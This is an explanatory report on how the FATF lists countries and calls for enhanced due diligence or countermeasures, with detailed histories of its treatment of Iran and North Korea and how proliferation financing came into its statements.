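# FATF countermeasures and proliferation-financing rules as tools against the spread of nuclear weapons

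## What is the FATF, and what can it do to a country?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing. Proliferation financing means raising, moving or providing funds for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The G7 group of leading industrial democracies founded the FATF at a summit in July 1989, when the main worry was drug money. The FATF issued forty Recommendations in 1990, expanded its work to terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and added rules on proliferation financing when it rewrote its standards in February 2012.

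The FATF started with 16 members and now has 40. They are the European Commission, the Gulf Cooperation Council, and 38 countries and territories, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. Russia is one of the 38, but the FATF suspended it in February 2023, and the suspension was still in force when the FATF (2026) reported on its June plenary. Iran and North Korea are not members.

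Most other countries belong indirectly, through nine regional bodies that apply the same standards to their own members, such as the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force and its Latin American counterpart GAFILAT. The FATF (2022) counted 205 jurisdictions in the whole network, each committed "at the highest political level" to the Recommendations.

That commitment is political. The FATF has no founding treaty, no court and no power to fine anyone. A plenary of member delegations meets every February, June and October and makes decisions by consensus. In practice, three or four objecting delegations are enough to stop a proposal. If the delegations can't reach consensus, the FATF's procedures keep the status quo.

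### From a Recommendation to a national law

A FATF Recommendation does not itself bind banks. It takes effect when a government turns it into domestic law. Parliament passes a statute, and a supervisor writes detailed rules under it and can punish banks that ignore them. In the United States, according to the National Law Review (2026), the duties that apply to a given customer or payment come from US statutes, regulations and sanctions, and banks still have to work out which of these apply when the FATF lists a country.

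The FATF checks whether countries have done this through mutual evaluation, a peer review by officials from other countries. Preparations begin at least 18 months before the plenary discusses the result. Assessors study the country's laws, visit it, and draft a report. The burden of proof lies with the country. The FATF (2022) divides the review into two parts:

- Technical compliance concerns whether the required laws and institutions exist and are in force. Each of the forty Recommendations gets one of four marks: compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
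- Effectiveness concerns whether the system works. Assessors rate eleven "Immediate Outcomes" as high, substantial, moderate or low. The eleventh covers proliferation financing.

A country can have a full set of laws and still get a poor report because its authorities never use them. The plenary decides the final text, so the report is a document of the FATF and its member governments, not only the opinion of a few assessors. Regional bodies should in principle follow the same or similar procedures, according to the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*.

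The report comes with a list of "key recommended actions". In the current round, which began in 2024 and runs on a six-year cycle, countries have three years to carry them out (FATF, 2022). In the follow-up, assessors count only laws in force by the deadline, with a narrow exception for statutes already enacted and about to take effect. If a member still falls short, the FATF sends a high-level mission to meet its ministers, may then issue a public statement, and can finally consider suspending the country or ending its membership.

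### The list of 2000 and its replacement

When a country's defects look more serious, the FATF can take the stronger step of naming it in public. It first did so in June 2000, when it labelled 15 of the 26 jurisdictions it had surveyed "non-cooperative countries or territories". It added eight more the following year. The typical complaint was that a jurisdiction would not tell foreign investigators who owned an account or a shell company, or could not because of its own secrecy laws.

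Critics objected that the label was wrong for many places on the list, which lacked the staff and institutions to police sophisticated financial crime rather than refusing to cooperate. Countries came off the list one by one, and the last, Myanmar, left in October 2006. The process that replaced the list began in 2007, and the FATF strengthened it in 2009, according to its *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*. G20 leaders were pressing for a more analytical method at the time. The newer process bases listing mainly on a country's results against a published standard, and it gives the country time and a written plan before the harshest label applies.

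### How a country gets onto a list today

A committee called the International Co-operation Review Group runs the process, and four regional "joint groups" do the detailed work. The steps below follow the October 2024 edition of the FATF's procedures, which it amended again in June 2026.

**Referral.** Bad marks are the usual way in. The plenary refers a country to the review group if any one of these holds:

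- It has 15 or more Recommendations marked partially compliant or non-compliant.
- It has such marks on three or more of six core Recommendations. These cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism-related sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.
- Its effectiveness is low on six or more of the eleven outcomes.
- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on nine or more, with at least two of them low.

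Recommendation 7, which requires countries to apply UN financial sanctions on proliferation, is not among the six. A country that does badly on proliferation financing and well on everything else will therefore not reach the review group through its marks. Any delegation can still nominate it on the ground of a substantial proliferation-financing threat. But nomination is rare, and by early 2023 it had started a review only once, when the United States nominated Pakistan. The FATF listed Pakistan in June 2018. Countries that stay outside the whole network or withhold their evaluation reports also face review.

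Among the countries referred to it, the review group gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries, and countries with more than 10 billion US dollars of broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits). The last threshold used to be 5 billion dollars of financial-sector assets. Of the 65 jurisdictions that the FATF listed between 2010 and 2020, none belonged to the G7 and only Argentina and Turkey belonged to the G20. The FATF (2024) hoped that its new criteria would halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists. The press release and the procedures differ on how far the criteria protect the poorest states. According to the press release, the FATF will leave a least developed country alone unless it agrees that the country poses a significant risk. Under the procedures, however, a least developed country above the 10-billion threshold gets priority unless the review group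 reaches consensus that it does *not* pose such a risk.

The country then has an observation period of 12 months, or normally two years if it is a least developed country, to work through its recommended actions. If the joint group finds at the end that the country has fully or largely done so, and the plenary agrees, the country leaves the process without being listed.

**Action plan and grey list.** If work remains, the joint group consults the country and draws up a revised plan with deadlines, and the FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment to it. Once the plenary adopts the plan, the country goes onto the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. The tasks in such plans are fairly ordinary. Bolivia, for example, made its commitment in June 2025, and a year later the FATF (2026) was still asking it to make sure that police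 can use special investigative techniques in laundering cases, supervise estate agents, lawyers and accountants, punish companies that break the rules on disclosing their real owners, and bring more prosecutions.

**Call for action.** The FATF moves a country to its list of "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", known as the blacklist, if the government refuses the commitment or makes too little progress. Too little progress typically means that most of the country's actions are unfinished when their deadlines pass. The FATF first asks other countries to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence. If the failure continues, it may call for countermeasures.

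To leave the grey list, a country must first finish its action plan. At least five officials from the joint group then visit, usually for two days, to confirm that the reforms are in place and that ministers intend to keep them. After the visit, the plenary decides whether to remove the country from the list.

Consensus matters at each of these points. If a joint group agrees on a proposal, the plenary can alter it only by consensus, which gives a united joint group considerable power. If the joint group splits and neither the review group nor the plenary can settle the matter, the country's status stays the same. A few determined governments can therefore keep a country on or off a list. Every public statement that calls for enhanced due diligence or countermeasures also needs the plenary's consensus.

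The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (June 2026) lists 22 jurisdictions on the grey list. On 30 October, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added no others, leaving 18.

| Status | On it at the end of October 2026 | What the FATF asks of other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grey list | 18 jurisdictions, among them Bolivia, Iraq, Kuwait and Vietnam | No blanket measures; banks weigh the listing when they judge risk |
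| Call for action: enhanced due diligence | Myanmar | Closer checks, in proportion to the risk |
| Call for action: countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrictions on dealings with the country, on top of closer checks |

### Enhanced due diligence and countermeasures

Both kinds of call are based on Recommendation 19, the standard on higher-risk countries. *FATF Recommendation 19*, a page from the Caribbean regional body CFATF, gives the text. Governments must require their financial institutions to apply enhanced due diligence when the FATF calls for it. They must also be able to impose countermeasures, either when the FATF asks or on their own initiative. Either response should be "effective and proportionate to the risks".

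Enhanced due diligence means closer checks than a bank normally makes. The bank might ask where a customer's money comes from, or require a senior manager to approve the relationship before it starts or continues. The bank may still do business with the customer. When the FATF calls only for enhanced due diligence, its procedures require it to make clear that it is not calling for countermeasures.

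Countermeasures limit business with the listed country. The Voice (2019), a newspaper in Saint Lucia, gave several examples when it explained the island's duties. A government may refuse to let banks from the listed country open branches or subsidiaries, and it may forbid its own banks to open any there. It may also require its own banks to review, change or end their correspondent relationships with banks in that country.

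These are examples from a longer list, and the FATF lets each government choose which to use. One state may respond to a call by banning new branches and another by cutting every banking link, and both can say they have applied countermeasures. A call for countermeasures is therefore much looser than an embargo, and anyone describing the countermeasures against Iran needs to specify which country's they mean.

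The FATF can press a country that faces only enhanced due diligence by threatening countermeasures, as it has with Myanmar. Myanmar has been on the call-for-action list since October 2022, but the FATF has called only for enhanced due diligence. In October 2026 the FATF warned that it would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by February 2027. It added that closer checks should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or remittances.

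### Correspondent banking

The measure on correspondent relationships has the widest effect of those in the Saint Lucian newspaper's list, because most banks cannot make foreign payments alone. Suppose an importer in La Paz owes dollars to a supplier in Hamburg. Her bank has no branch in New York, so it keeps a dollar account with an American bank, its correspondent. It tells the correspondent to send the money from that account to the American bank where the supplier's German bank keeps its dollars. The German bank then credits the supplier. If the correspondent closes the account, the bank in La Paz must find another correspondent or send its payments through a third bank that still has one. If every correspondent does the same, the importer cannot pay in dollars at all, even if her business is legitimate.

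US rules require American banks assessing a foreign bank's account to consider that bank's home jurisdiction, including its anti-money-laundering regime and supervision. A FATF listing is obvious evidence for that judgement, so it can affect a country's banks even when no government has ordered any action.

### Security Council sanctions

UN sanctions have a different legal basis. The UN Security Council, which has fifteen member states, five of them with a veto, can order sanctions that every UN member is legally required to carry out. These can include arms embargoes, bans on trade in particular goods, and travel bans, but banks are most concerned with targeted financial sanctions. The Council or one of its committees puts a named person, company or agency on a list, and every state must then ensure that anyone holding that party's assets freezes them and that nobody provides it with funds.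 The owner keeps title to the frozen assets but cannot use them.

A FATF listing is a judgement on a country's financial controls. It names no particular parties, and in principle a government can end it by passing and enforcing laws, whatever its armed forces are doing. Myanmar's case, for example, largely concerns fraud and cyber-scam operations. A Security Council listing names particular parties to a weapons programme and binds banks regardless of how good their country's financial controls are. The National Law Review advised American banks that a country's removal from the FATF grey list should never automatically clear a sanctions restriction.

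For Iran and North Korea, it is harder to separate the FATF's judgement of their financial controls from its reaction to their weapons programmes. The FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* gives "heightened proliferation financing risks" as the reason for repeating the call for countermeasures against these countries. The same statement faults Iran for reporting no material change in its action plan, and North Korea for failing to address its deficiencies.

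## How has the FATF dealt with Iran since 2007?

The FATF first publicly expressed concern about Iran on 11 October 2007, in the two-sentence *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement Regarding Iran* (2007). The FATF said that Iran had no comprehensive system against money laundering and terrorist financing, and asked Iran to fix this urgently, including the defects that the International Monetary Fund had identified a year earlier. It did not yet ask other countries to do anything.

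Iranian officials met the FATF in Paris in January 2008, with a senior US Treasury official present, according to a press report on TradeArabia. The next month, Iranian state television announced that the president had ordered the Economy Ministry to carry out an anti-money-laundering law. On 28 February the FATF encouraged Iran to keep talking, but it also called on all countries to have their banks take the defects in Iran's controls into account "for enhanced due diligence", according to the text published by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. In October the FATF (2008) credited Iran with first steps against money laundering but was "particularly concerned" that it had made no corresponding effort against terrorist financing. It asked countries to strengthen their defences.

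The FATF first called for countermeasures against Iran in February 2009 (on the 25th according to later FATF statements, on the 26th according to the title of the original page). The FATF (2009) particularly wanted Iran to make terrorist financing a crime and set up a working system for banks to report suspicious transactions. It asked other governments to apply "effective counter-measures", stop anyone from using correspondent accounts to get round them, and consider the risks when an Iranian bank asked to open a branch, but it gave them little detail about how to do so.

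### The action plan of 2016

The FATF's call for countermeasures stood for more than seven years. In June 2016, Iran adopted an action plan, made a high-level political commitment to it and decided to seek technical help. In exchange, the FATF's *Public Statement* (2016) suspended the countermeasures for twelve months and warned that they would return if Iran made too little progress. The FATF extended the suspension a year later, and its *Public Statement* (2017) mentions "relevant steps" that Iran had taken.

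The plan expired in January 2018 with much of the work undone, but the FATF did not restore the countermeasures at once. In October 2019 it asked for three partial measures, which it listed again in its October 2025 statement: more inspections of the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Iranian financial institutions, more reporting of transactions, and stricter external audits of financial groups with branches or subsidiaries in Iran. These added scrutiny without forbidding any business. In February 2020 the FATF called for full countermeasures again, and they have stayed in place since.

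| Date | What the FATF did | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2007 | Expressed concern | No comprehensive system against money laundering and terrorist financing |
| February 2008 | Called for enhanced due diligence | The same defects |
| February 2009 | Called for countermeasures | Failure to address the risk of terrorist financing |
| June 2016 | Suspended countermeasures | Iran's commitment to an action plan |
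| October 2019 | Called for three partial measures | Lack of progress on the plan |
| February 2020 | Called for full countermeasures | Plan still incomplete |
| October 2025 | Named two countermeasures | Plan still incomplete; terrorist financing and proliferation financing |
| February 2026 | Named four countermeasures | The same |

### Why sources date the blacklisting differently

Radio Farda (2026), the Persian service of Radio Free Europe, writes that Iran returned to the blacklist in 2020, which implies that it had left. But the US Institute of Peace's Iran website headlined its report on the June 2016 decision *Financial Task Force Keeps Iran on Blacklist*. Other accounts date the blacklisting from 2009.

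Each of these dates is defensible, because a country can be on the blacklist without facing countermeasures, as Myanmar is today. In June 2016 the FATF (2016) moved Iran into that milder category and said Iran would stay on the public statement until it had completed the plan. Iran never left the blacklist if the term means the whole document, but if it means countermeasures, Iran was on it from February 2009 to June 2016 and has been on it again since February 2020. A study that measures the effect of listing on trade or banking from 2020 therefore treats Iran as newly listed, even though the FATF had already been issuing warnings about it for twelve years.

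### Terrorist financing came first, proliferation later

By 2009 the UN Security Council had imposed several rounds of sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, but the FATF did not cite that programme as a reason in any of its statements from 2007 to 2009. The FATF had no standard on proliferation financing at the time, so it could hardly have faulted Iran for failing to meet one. It adopted such a standard in February 2012, but its reasoning did not change immediately. That same month, the FATF (2012) reaffirmed its call for countermeasures and referred to the "continuing terrorist financing threat emanating from Iran".

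The FATF changed its entry on Iran in October 2025, a month after the snapback procedure restored the earlier UN sanctions. In the new entry, it cited Security Council resolutions on Iran's failure to meet its nuclear obligations, reminded countries of their duty to address proliferation-financing risks from Iran, and gave proliferation financing as a ground for the countermeasures, alongside terrorist financing. A few days later, the FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* confirmed that Recommendation 7 covered the restored resolutions.

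The FATF justified the countermeasures of 2009 and 2020 by Iran's treatment of terrorist financing and its unfinished plan. They may have made nuclear procurement harder, but they were not nuclear sanctions, and a nuclear settlement would not lift them under the FATF's stated terms. Iran stays on the list until it completes the plan, which dates from 2016 and whose open items are about banking and criminal law.

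### The argument inside Iran over two conventions

The most contested part of the plan is the demand that Iran join two treaties. The Palermo Convention requires states to act against organised crime and money laundering and to help one another's investigators. The Terrorist Financing Convention requires them to criminalise giving or collecting money for terrorism.

Iranian governments that wanted normal banking have pushed for both. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran cannot get sanctions lifted without settling the FATF question, Radio Farda reports. His opponents warn that full compliance could restrict Iran's funding of armed groups abroad, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. The hardline newspaper Kayhan also argued in September 2025 that joining such Western-dominated arrangements would in practice give Iran's enemies its complete financial and banking information.

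Hardliners in Iran blocked the remaining bills for years. Al Jazeera's *Iran seeks to get out of FATF blacklist amid domestic political divisions* traces this to 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran's concessions under the deal had failed to protect it, which made further concessions difficult to argue for.

Iran resumed work on the two conventions in 2025, when its Expediency Council, which settles disputes over legislation, approved both with conditions. Iran told the FATF in September 2025 that it had ratified Palermo, and in January 2026 it reported on both treaties.

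Iran set its conditions through reservations, which are declarations that limit what a treaty requires of a state. It attached ten across the two conventions, and the FATF did not accept its defence of five of them, according to Iran's Financial Intelligence Centre, the government office that handles FATF matters. In February 2026 the FATF called the reservations to both treaties "overly broad" and said that Iran's domestic law also did not meet its standards. The FATF's statement does not specify which clauses it objects to.

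The first item on the FATF's list of unfinished work makes the likely reason clearer. Iranian law exempts from its terrorist-financing offence certain groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism". Iran International's *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* notes that the FATF took this phrase from Tehran's own language. If an Iranian donor wires money to Hezbollah, and the Iranian authorities treat Hezbollah as such a group, the donor has committed no crime in Iran. His bank has no offence to report and no ground for freezing the money, and a foreign prosecutor who asks Iran for evidence can expect to be told that there is nothing to investigate.

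A reservation that preserves this exemption would defeat much of the Terrorist Financing Convention's purpose. Article 6 requires states to ensure that political or ideological aims never justify the acts the convention covers. But for the Iranian state, the distinction between terrorism and resistance to occupation is a matter of principle, and its regional alliances depend on it. Kayhan treats support for resistance groups as a red line. Better-drafted reservations might resolve some of the five disputed points, but resolving this one would require one side to give way.

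### From two countermeasures to four

In February 2020 the FATF called for countermeasures against Iran but let each government choose which to apply. It named two countermeasures in October 2025. In February 2026 it named four and extended them to virtual asset service providers, firms that exchange, transfer or hold crypto-assets for customers.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
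| Iranian firms that want to open offices abroad | Refuse financial institutions, or take Iran's weak controls into account | The same, and for crypto firms too |
| Foreign firms that want to open offices in Iran | Forbid financial institutions to do so, or take Iran's weak controls into account | The same, and for crypto firms too |
| Business with Iran and people in Iran | Not named | Limit it according to risk, including crypto transactions |
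| Correspondent relationships | Not named | Forbid new ones and require a review of existing ones |
| Aid, food, health supplies, embassy costs and remittances | Not named | Handle payments according to risk |

The two measures of October 2025 were mild in practice. Few foreign banks were probably planning a branch in Tehran, and the words "or otherwise taking into account" let a government satisfy the request without refusing anybody. The February 2026 additions affect ordinary payments. A bank with no Iranian correspondent may no longer take one on, and a bank that has one must re-examine the relationship. The extension to crypto firms closes a gap, since a customer whose bank turns down a transfer can try to send the same value through an exchange. The last row of the table, also new, responds to the known loss of trade in food and medicine when banks withdraw.

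Even the longer list is less severe than the FATF's measures for North Korea, which call on countries to terminate correspondent relationships. In Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*, Khani, the Iranian official in charge of the FATF file, stresses that banks and intermediaries linked to North Koreans have lost all access to global financial services, while foreign banks still serve Iranians under tight controls. He adds that some countries already apply harsher measures to Iran in some cases.

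The FATF repeated its February text on Iran in June 2026. In October, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported FinCEN's notice to American banks that the four countermeasures remained in place.

### The statement of October 2026

The FATF revised its assessment of Iran on 30 October 2026. According to the summary in *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), published by the Finnish financial supervisor FIN-FSA, Iran had made "limited progress on technical compliance" by setting up a framework for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets. The FATF still found "fundamental deficiencies", as Iran's law did not adequately criminalise terrorist financing or create a proper system of targeted financial sanctions.

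The FATF also became more specific about the remedy, telling Iran to change its primary legislation so that no exception could limit the terrorist-financing offence or the freezing of assets in ways that conflict with the standards. Parliament, or whoever can overrule it, will therefore have to deal with the exemption itself, because new regulations under the existing law will not be enough.

Both Iranian camps claimed that the statement proved them right. The Financial Intelligence Centre announced that FATF members had agreed that Iran had made progress on ten items of the plan, and that this was the first public FATF statement to acknowledge such progress. In February the centre had counted 24 open items and said that eight of them had moved up to "partly accepted". The ten may include those eight. Either way, most of the plan remains open, as the FATF says.

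Kayhan ran a report from the Fars news agency that accused the centre of inventing an achievement. The report argued that ratification was supposed to get Iran off the blacklist, yet Iran was still on it and now faced an explicit demand to rewrite its laws. Masoud Barati, an economic commentator quoted in the report, complained that nobody had lost his job over the failed promise. He has a point about the incentives, because within a month of Iran's report that it had ratified both conventions, the FATF went from two named countermeasures to four. But the FATF never promised relief for ratification alone. It has offered to decide on next steps, "including whether to suspend countermeasures", if Iran ratifies *and implements* the conventions in line with the standards. An Iranian politician would have trouble winning support at home for an offer that commits the FATF only to a discussion.

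### Was the listing political?

Iranian officials and newspapers have long said that the United States uses the FATF against Iran. Some of the evidence supports them.

The most awkward part of the FATF's record is how its statement of February 2009 treated Iran compared with other countries. Turkmenistan had made no progress towards adopting an anti-money-laundering law, and the FATF noted "the lack of an AML/CFT regime" there (any system against money laundering and terrorist financing), yet it only told banks to take appropriate measures. Uzbekistan had effectively repealed its rules by presidential decree, as the FATF (2008) had complained a year earlier, and the FATF called for stronger preventive measures. Iran had at least taken first steps on money laundering, but it faced countermeasures. The FATF's explanation was the threat of terrorist financing. That reason is coherent, since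 a country whose banks may fund armed groups abroad is more dangerous to others than one that has simply failed to legislate, but it means that the FATF was judging more than Iran's laws.

On the day of the February 2008 statement, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) Public Statement on Iran* (2008) commended the FATF for "its responsible action". The timing of later decisions follows nuclear diplomacy rather closely. The FATF suspended the countermeasures five months after the nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, and it added proliferation financing to its reasons a month after the deal's UN provisions collapsed.

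Iran also has little voice in the process. It belongs to none of the FATF's regional bodies, and a deputy economy minister complained in Iran Daily's *FATF reviewing Iran's call for suspension of US, Israel membership* that the listing deprives Iran of chances to build support among friendly members. The United States and Israel, which have both attacked Iran, are full members. Iran has asked the FATF to suspend them and says the FATF's president replied that the appeal "will be considered". Barati contrasts the FATF's silence about the attacks with its moves against Russia over the war in Ukraine. The complaint of a double standard is fair with regard to how the FATF treats members that start wars, but it has no bearing on whether Iranian banks check their customers.

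The FATF groups the open items in Iran's action plan under six headings, and three have no obvious connection with foreign policy. Iran has to set enforceable rules on customer checks, show that it finds and punishes unlicensed money-transfer businesses, and make sure that banks verify the names of payer and payee on wire transfers. Countries that have no quarrel with the United States face the same kind of demands, and Iran could have met them at any time since 2016 without changing its policy on Hezbollah. The requirements under the other three headings, which cover the terrorist-financing offence, the freezing of terrorist assets and the two conventions, do conflict with that policy, but the FATF applies those rules to every country too.

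Iran's Financial Intelligence Centre alleges American and Israeli obstruction, but it attributes the failure to complete the plan to delays in domestic decisions and says the responsible agencies have not fully done their work.

The FATF's actions after 2018 also suggest that it does not simply follow Washington. The United States left the nuclear deal that year and began a campaign of "maximum pressure". Iran's plan had already expired, so the FATF had procedural grounds to restore countermeasures immediately, but it waited until February 2020. Because a call for countermeasures needs consensus, China and Russia, both active members at the time, must have allowed it.

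Politics probably affected when and how severely the FATF acted against Iran, but the defects it cites are real and largely of Iran's making. Iran still has good reason to worry about the consensus rule. The United States could not have listed Iran alone, but with two or three allies it could block a delisting even if Iran completed every item in its action plan. The centre in Tehran finds it somewhat reassuring that American and Israeli representatives did not stop the FATF from acknowledging progress in October 2026. But allowing a sentence of faint praise is a much smaller concession than agreeing to suspend countermeasures, and Iran has not yet completed enough of the plan to find out whether they would agree to that.

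## How has the FATF dealt with North Korea?

The FATF first publicly named North Korea in February 2010, after the country had tested two nuclear devices, in 2006 and 2009. The FATF (2010) listed it among the countries that had not committed to an action plan, but called for countermeasures only against Iran. A year later, the FATF (2011) welcomed North Korea's "initial engagement" but called for countermeasures against it as well, citing money laundering and terrorist financing. As with Iran, the FATF did not mention nuclear weapons and mostly left governments to choose the countermeasures.

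### Engagement from 2012 to 2016

From October 2012 North Korea had further direct contact with the FATF and approached its regional body, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), about joining. Ten days after North Korea's third nuclear test, the FATF (2013) encouraged it to agree on an action plan. But the APG expected members and observers to follow UN resolutions, and North Korea wanted that condition removed, according to a South Korean press report in NK Econ Watch's blog chronology, *DPRK and FATF (UPDATED)*. By February 2014 the FATF was asking North Korea to "engage again" (FATF, 2014).

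North Korea then dropped its objection, and in July 2014 the APG's members unanimously admitted it as an observer. A South Korean official called its motive "a mystery to us". Banking trouble is a plausible motive. In May 2013 the state-owned Bank of China had closed the accounts of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, which manages the country's hard currency. Daniel Pinkston of the International Crisis Group thought membership would help North Korea if it ever had to persuade Beijing to keep sanctions from reaching Chinese banks. Christopher Green of the news site Daily NK also suspected a domestic motive, since the government wanted more control over private financiers.

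On paper, North Korea did much of what the FATF asks. Its central bank governor wrote to the FATF in January 2015, committing the country to an action plan, and a deputy premier took charge of a national coordinating committee. In April 2016 the country adopted a 40-article law covering customer checks, suspicious transaction reports and a financial intelligence unit.

The FATF (2015) acknowledged the letter and kept the countermeasures. In June 2016, by contrast, it suspended countermeasures against Iran for twelve months after Iran committed to a plan of its own. The FATF had reasons to doubt North Korea's promise. A North Korean spokesman claimed that the country had carried out almost all of the promised measures long ago, which suggested little interest in reform. NK Econ Watch also found it odd that the central bank was in charge, because it held only accounts in North Korean won. But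 Iran had only made a promise at that point too. Nuclear diplomacy probably explains much of the difference, since Iran's nuclear deal had taken effect in January 2016, the same month in which North Korea tested its fourth device.

North Korea also had little to gain from further reform. Tristan Webb, a former North Korea analyst at the British Foreign Office, pointed out in 2016 that meeting the FATF's standards would not necessarily lift the financial sanctions. In September 2024 the APG removed North Korea as an observer after six years without engagement, according to EAG, the FATF's Eurasian regional body. Korea Daily's *Nuclear weapon-developing North Korea loses observer status with anti-money laundering group* reports that North Korea had not met its obligations to receive an APG delegation and help draft progress reports, and that it ignored a warning in 2023.

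In KCNA's *Press Statement by Spokesperson for DPRK NCC for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), North Korea responded that it had "no regret". It accused the APG of subjecting it to countermeasures every year since 2011 under American pressure, although the FATF, not the APG, had called for them.

### How weapons entered the text

In February, after the fourth nuclear test, the FATF (2016) still based its statement on money laundering and terrorist financing. In March the Security Council adopted resolution 2270, which imposed much tougher financial sanctions, and the FATF revised its own text to match over the rest of the year.

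| Statement | Threats the FATF named | What it asked of other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2011 | Money laundering, terrorist financing | Unspecified countermeasures; caution when North Korean banks ask to open branches |
| June 2016 | The same, plus proliferation financing | Also apply UN targeted financial sanctions and review existing branches and relationships |
| October 2016 | The same | Close branches and end correspondent relationships "where required by relevant UNSC Resolutions" |
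| June 2026 | The same, with a warning about growing financial connections | Three countermeasures, without that qualification |

The sanctions blog freekorea.us argued in *This time, FATF's warning on North Korea really is a big deal* that the FATF's October 2016 text was "belatedly" implementing resolution 2270, and the wording does closely follow orders that the Security Council had given in March. This explains the text better than Gephardt Daily's *Financial regulator adopts sanctions against North Korea banks, transactions*, which presented it as a response to North Korea's fifth nuclear test that September, though the test may have added urgency.

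North Korea complained through its state news agency, KCNA (2016), that the FATF was passing off Security Council sanctions as an "international standard". North Korea was right that the two were linked, because the FATF's standards had included the Council's financial sanctions on proliferation since 2012. Its claim that the Council's resolutions are illegal is much weaker, since every UN member has accepted a duty to carry out the Council's decisions.

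After the Council tightened the sanctions again in 2017, the FATF (2017) issued a separate statement on North Korea. It said it was "deeply concerned" about proliferation financing and reminded countries of the standards that already applied.

### What the three countermeasures require

The FATF asks every country to terminate correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, which means making its own banks close any accounts they hold for North Korean ones. The UN Security Council had already required this in resolution 2270, which gave states ninety days to end such relationships and banned new ones unless the Council's sanctions committee approved them in advance.

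Countries must also *close any branches or subsidiaries of North Korean banks* on their territory. Resolution 2270 had already ordered this, with the same ninety-day deadline, and also covered representative offices. The Council also forbade foreign banks to open new offices or accounts in North Korea, which is not among the FATF's three countermeasures.

The request to *limit business relationships and financial transactions with North Korean persons* is broader and vaguer. UN resolutions cover part of it by requiring states to freeze the assets of listed parties, ban joint ventures with North Korean firms, and stop North Koreans from earning income on their territory. But UN law does not ban all payments to North Koreans. A bank may still be able to serve a North Korean trading company under UN rules if the company is on no sanctions list and deals in permitted goods. The FATF wants governments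 to restrict that business as well, but "limit" sets no minimum. One government may require official approval for each payment, while another only asks its banks to make extra checks.

The North Korean entry also lacks two things that the FATF added to its Iranian entry in February 2026: an instruction on handling payments for food, medicine and aid, and an explicit mention of crypto firms. The second omission is surprising because North Korea relies heavily on stolen crypto-assets, although a limit on "financial transactions" should cover such assets.

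### What a listing adds when few bank ties remain

The FATF's call probably did little by itself to cut North Korea's remaining bank ties. China has belonged to the FATF since 2007, yet the Bank of China kept accounts open for North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank for more than two years after the February 2011 call. It closed them in May 2013, two months after the US Treasury sanctioned the Foreign Trade Bank. American banks had even less to change. By November 2017, UN and US sanctions already barred them from most transactions involving North Korea, according to *FinCEN Updates List of Jurisdictions with AML/CFT Regime Deficiencies*.

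The listing is more useful for spreading and checking existing rules. National regulators pass the FATF's statements on to the firms they supervise. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA (2017), told banks to give "special attention" to North Korean business. The city's estate agents' regulator has posted on its website a Security Bureau notice (2026) with the FATF's current text on North Korea. An estate agent could easily handle a flat purchase by a North Korean front company, and few estate agents read Security Council resolutions.

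The FATF can also send assessors to check whether a country applies the rules, which the Security Council does not do. The FATF has promised to monitor both the UN asset freezes and the countermeasures against North Korea. But its leverage is limited, because poor ratings on proliferation financing alone do not put a country on the grey list.

The FATF listing now gives North Korea very little incentive to change its own laws, because UN law would still forbid correspondent relationships with its banks even if it completed an action plan and the FATF removed it from the list. Iran can at least hope that completing its action plan would bring back some foreign banks.

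### The warning of 2024

In February 2024 the FATF warned that North Korea had increased its "connectivity with the international financial system". It repeated the warning in June 2026 and in October, when it kept the three countermeasures in place. The FATF has not quantified the increase or named the banks and countries involved, so outsiders can't tell how large it is. Accounts in Russian banks are one likely channel.

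In its June 2026 statement, the FATF also recalls the Security Council's finding that North Korea often uses front companies, shell companies, joint ventures and opaque ownership structures to violate sanctions. These methods can get around the two countermeasures that concern North Korean banks. A company registered in a third country but controlled by a North Korean agent can open an account at a local bank and pay suppliers from it without involving a North Korean bank. The local bank may not discover the connection to North Korea unless it investigates who really owns the company. The FATF therefore asks countries to apply enhanced due diligence to North Korea's ability to have others make transactions for it.

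### The end of the Panel of Experts

Banks and governments used to learn about such companies from the UN Panel of Experts, a small group of specialists who had investigated sanctions evasion for the Security Council's North Korea committee since 2009. The Council had to renew the Panel's mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024 and China abstained, according to *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal. The Panel disbanded the next month, but the sanctions stayed in force.

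In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to fill the gap. They are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The team has published three reports:

- In May 2025 it described military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. North Korea called the team a "bogus group" with no legal standing, according to TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia*.
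- In October 2025 it reported on North Korea's cyber operations and its IT workers abroad.
- In September 2026 it turned to North Koreans working abroad more generally.

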